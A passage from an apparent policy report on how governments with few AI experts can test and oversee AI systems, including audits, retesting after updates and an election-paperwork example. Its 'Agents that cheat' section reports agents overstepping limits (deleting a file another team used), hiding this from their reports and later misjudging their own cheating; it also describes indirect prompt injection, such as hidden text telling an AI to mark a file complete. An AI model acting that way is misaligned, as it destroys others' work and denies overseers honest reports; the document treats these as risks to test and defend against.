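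The model scored 3.9 million children and alerted officials to the top 5 per cent, or 195,000. If the rates held for all 3.9 million, about 11,700 children would later have been separated. The alerts would have included about 8,500 of them and missed about 3,200, and more than 95 per cent of the alerts would have concerned other children. A ministry that receives a score like 0.94 should ask how many cases the system misses, how many of its alerts are false, and how both figures differ between groups. In a published audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, Eticas found that 67.9 per cent of alerts were right for men aged 18 to 39 but only 39.3 per cent for women of the same age.

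### Testing again after an update

A test result applies to one version of a system. When the developer replaces the model, officials can put the old test questions to both versions during the notice period and count the questions that only one version answers correctly. Suppose there are 12 such questions, and the new version gets 10 of them wrong. If the two versions were equally good, each of these questions would be a coin toss, and a result at least that bad for the new version would occur only about 2 per cent of the time, so the ministry would have good grounds to object. If the new version got 6 out of 9 wrong, a result at least that bad would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so the ministry should test more questions before objecting.

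Language models may also answer the same question differently on different days. Testers should therefore ask each important question several times.

Between updates, an official can mark 20 randomly chosen real answers every week, which takes under two hours. If none of the 1,040 answers marked in a year contains a serious error, the highest plausible rate of such errors is about 0.3 per cent, provided the model has not changed. Weekly marking also catches problems that the original test questions missed, such as a new law that nobody has added to the website.

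### Agents that cheat

Governments are beginning to buy agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. An agent can take a shortcut that its user would have forbidden and then report the job as finished, and nobody would notice the shortcut from the report.

The security company Gray Swan published a comparison in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test that gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent was asked to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

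| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The first and last models in the table carry very different risks. Even two of Google's models differ by more than 50 points, so a buyer can learn little from the company's name. A ministry needs to know exactly which model its integrator will use and whether the integrator may swap it for a cheaper one.

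The smaller gaps are less reliable. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent, the plausible range runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The ranking also changes with the hazard. Gray Swan tests models against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the AI will read. Google's newest models were among the strongest on this test, while attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time, apparently when they had up to 15 attempts. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, including some of those it ranks. It has a written policy on such conflicts of interest and publishes the full data.

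Asking an AI agent whether it cheated is a poor check. In cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, all five leading models cheated, and afterwards they called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute found the cheating by having another AI system read the complete record of each agent's reasoning and actions. It treats its counts as lower bounds because that system can miss cases.

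A government that uses agents therefore needs a record of every step they took. The GSA clause requires vendors to supply a summary of the recorded steps and the sources the model used, though according to the clause this summary does not explain the model's reasoning. A ministry without staff to review such records can restrict agents to tasks in which they cannot delete or publish anything, or make a payment, until a named official approves.

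### Outside evaluators

Few outsiders have examined the AI systems that governments use in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for independent reviews of systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, and counted fewer than 20 published in a decade. They found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa. In 2024, Britain had 524 firms selling services to check AI.

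There is evidence that AI systems can be assessed on a small budget. Working with the German development agency GIZ, Eticas made thirteen light assessments in Africa and Asia between 2022 and 2026. The systems included a chatbot for finding government services in Kenya, a tool that summarises public audit reports in Uganda, and a landslide warning system in Rwanda. The teams opened their code and data to the assessors, who found something to fix in every case. For a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields from photographs, for instance, they advised removing farmers' personal details before the data was published. The method and its templates are public, so other teams can reuse them.

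Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the real shortage is money, and that skills will follow once somebody pays for audits. They have an interest in this conclusion, since Eticas does audits and Galdon Clavell heads an international association of auditors. Their own examples also complicate it, because money can pay for an auditor to find a fault, but the ministry still has to correct it. In several projects, they write, the most important problems lay in the institutions around the model, such as offices without the staff or authority to respond to its warnings.

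Galdon Clavell and Magaard make a stronger case for compulsory publication. Eticas delivered its report on the child-risk model in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it, although the system had been scoring children who were unlike any in its training data. Amnesty International could not complete an audit of a welfare system in Telangana, India, because it was refused access. A contract can avoid both outcomes if it gives outside evaluators access and sets a publication date before the findings are known. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want donors to impose these conditions and to include evaluation in the system's budget.

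National AI safety institutes can give a government only limited help in overseeing a vendor. The average institute has a budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff, who study dangers from frontier models and do not inspect the systems a government already uses. The institutes' international network has eleven members, of which only Kenya and Singapore are from the global South, and Segun and colleagues found in 2025 that no African country had a dedicated institute. A ministry can still consult the British institute's publications when shortlisting models.

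The leading AI laboratories now give independent evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November, and can ask them to delay publication. These evaluators may discover that a model deceives its users, which no ministry could easily establish alone, but they will not discover that it gives bad advice about Ugandan land law in Luganda.

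African states could pool the work between these two levels. Several countries use Swahili, French or Portuguese, and many ministries will end up buying the same few models. In an invented example, testing a model's language skills, security and behaviour as an agent costs $200,000, and testing it on one country's rules costs $30,000. A state acting alone pays $230,000, but if ten states split the first cost, each pays $50,000. A shared testing team could also tell all ten governments when an update made a model worse. It would need a budget that doesn't come from the vendors, and rules that let it publish findings that embarrass a member government.

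### Which tasks an official can check

How much oversight a system needs depends heavily on whether an ordinary official can tell when its output is wrong. Under the principle of software independence, paper ballots gave election officials that ability, and some other government work has a similar check.

| Task for an AI system | What an official can compare the output with | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
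| Copy vote totals from results forms | The forms, and party agents' copies | Use it, and publish the scans |
| List missing items in an application | The application and a checklist | Use it, with an official making the decision |
| Translate a public notice | The original, if the official reads both languages | Use it after review |
| Answer questions about benefits | The published rules | Use it, check a sample and let people appeal |
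| Choose tax returns for inspection | The inspectors' findings, for the returns they inspect | Use it, and inspect some returns at random |
| Predict which children are in danger | Events months later, which the state's own actions may change | Use it as one source of advice, after a published audit |
| Judge whether somebody threatens public order | No reliable record | Leave it to officials who must give reasons |

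A partial check of a model can mislead. For example, if tax inspectors visit only the businesses that the model flags, they will learn how often it flags honest taxpayers, but not how many cheats it misses. They can estimate how many it misses by also inspecting a small number of businesses at random.

Officials also have to make the comparison, and a busy clerk may approve whatever appears on the screen. A supervisor can test this by slipping a few wrong outputs into the queue each week and counting how many the clerks catch. If they catch few, then in practice the system is making the decisions.

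The speed of the check matters too. If an official needs twenty minutes to verify something that takes twenty minutes to do, the system saves the government no time, though it may provide a second opinion.

### An example: nomination papers

Suppose an election commission expects 8,000 candidates for parliament and local councils, who will all file their papers in the same week. Each file contains a form, a copy of an identity document, a letter from the party, a list of supporters and a receipt for the deposit. The commission wants an AI assistant to read the scanned files and show an officer which items seem to be missing or inconsistent, and on which page.

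The commission first writes down that the assistant may not decide who can stand for election or answer questions of judgement, such as whether a signature is forged or a past conviction disqualifies a candidate. An officer decides every case and signs the decision.

Under the tender, each bidder processes the same 600 test files at the commission's offices on a single day. Staff make the files from the last election's papers, with the names changed. Half are complete, and half have one planted defect, such as an expired identity card. Some should contain names spelled differently on two documents, which is common where people use more than one language. A few should contain white text on a white background that instructs an AI system to report the file as complete, because a dishonest candidate could easily try this kind of prompt injection. The commission publishes the scores but withholds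 the files so that it can use them in later tests.

The winning integrator signs under national law and provides a local bank guarantee. The contract names one version of the model, which must either have a published retirement date after the last possible appeal or be an open-weight copy on the commission's own server. The commission owns the checklist, the instructions to the model and the logs. Two weeks before nominations open, staff repeat the test with the final system. If it fails, or if a foreign order cuts off the model as in June 2026, officers use the same checklist on paper. The commission can't waive this rule, because its members will be under the most pressure to do so at that point.

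When candidates file their papers, an officer numbers the pages and gives each candidate a stamped copy. This has to happen before anybody scans the file. Otherwise, if a page went missing, nobody could tell whether the candidate left it out, the scanner missed it or a dishonest official removed it.

Suppose that 800 of the 8,000 files have a real defect. Even if the assistant made no mistakes on the 300 complete test files, it could still wrongly flag up to 1 per cent of the 7,200 complete files, or about 72. In each case, an officer opens the page that the assistant cited, finds the document and clears the candidate within minutes. Missed defects are harder to find because nobody has a reason to look at those files. Officers therefore draw 500 of the unflagged files by lottery, in front of party agents, and check them by hand. If they find no defects, probably fewer than 0.6 per cent of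 the unflagged files, or about 43, have one. Officers could check the remaining unflagged files after the rush, starting with the closest contests.

The commission also publishes the number of flags, and the number that officers overruled, for each party and region. If officers overruled most of the flags against the ruling party but few of those against its rivals, opposition lawyers could start by investigating that difference.

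A rejected candidate gets a letter that names the missing item and the legal rule, and can take that letter to the tribunal with the stamped copy of the file. If the rejection says the party's letter is missing but it is on page 4 of the stamped copy, the candidate wins, and the judges don't need to know why the AI assistant missed it. An officer who writes only that "the system rejected the file" has given no reason, and the tribunal should overturn the decision.

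The logs matter in a different kind of appeal, where a candidate accuses the commission of favouring a rival whose papers were defective. The judges would want to see whether the assistant flagged the rival's file, which officer cleared it and when. If the commission has lost those records, the judges can draw an adverse inference, as Kenya's Supreme Court did in 2017.

None of this helps a candidate whom guards turn away from the building before the deadline. A partisan officer can also abuse the assistant by using a flag as an excuse to keep an opponent waiting. A short legal time limit for clearing each flag would reduce that risk more than any improvement in the software.

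### Whether oversight needs the missing experts

A state with no AI experts can carry out only part of these arrangements. It needs specialists to secure the log server, look for hidden instructions in documents, and notice when a vendor's test setup differs from the live service. A ministry that hires such specialists will often lose them to better-paid work.

Governments already employ the people needed for much of the rest. An experienced benefits officer knows the right answer to a question about benefits better than an AI engineer does. At 15 minutes per question, two officers would spend about 75 hours between them writing answers to 300 questions. Marking the chatbot's replies would take another 25 hours, and repeating the test after an update would take little more than those 25 hours. A pooled team could supply everyone with a spreadsheet for the statistics.

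The ministry's officials could write the test cases and judge the answers, while a shared regional team handles security and examines the models. The state's auditor, who already has the right to demand documents, could check that the tests took place. A ministry that can't spare two officials for a week or two should postpone the purchase, because it probably couldn't deal with the complaints that a faulty system would cause.

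Officials may ignore their own experts, which is a harder problem than the shortage of experts. In 2012, Kenya's election commission bought verification kits against its technology director's advice. A small team's test results will have no more effect than his warning did unless the law bars the use of any system that has not passed the test.
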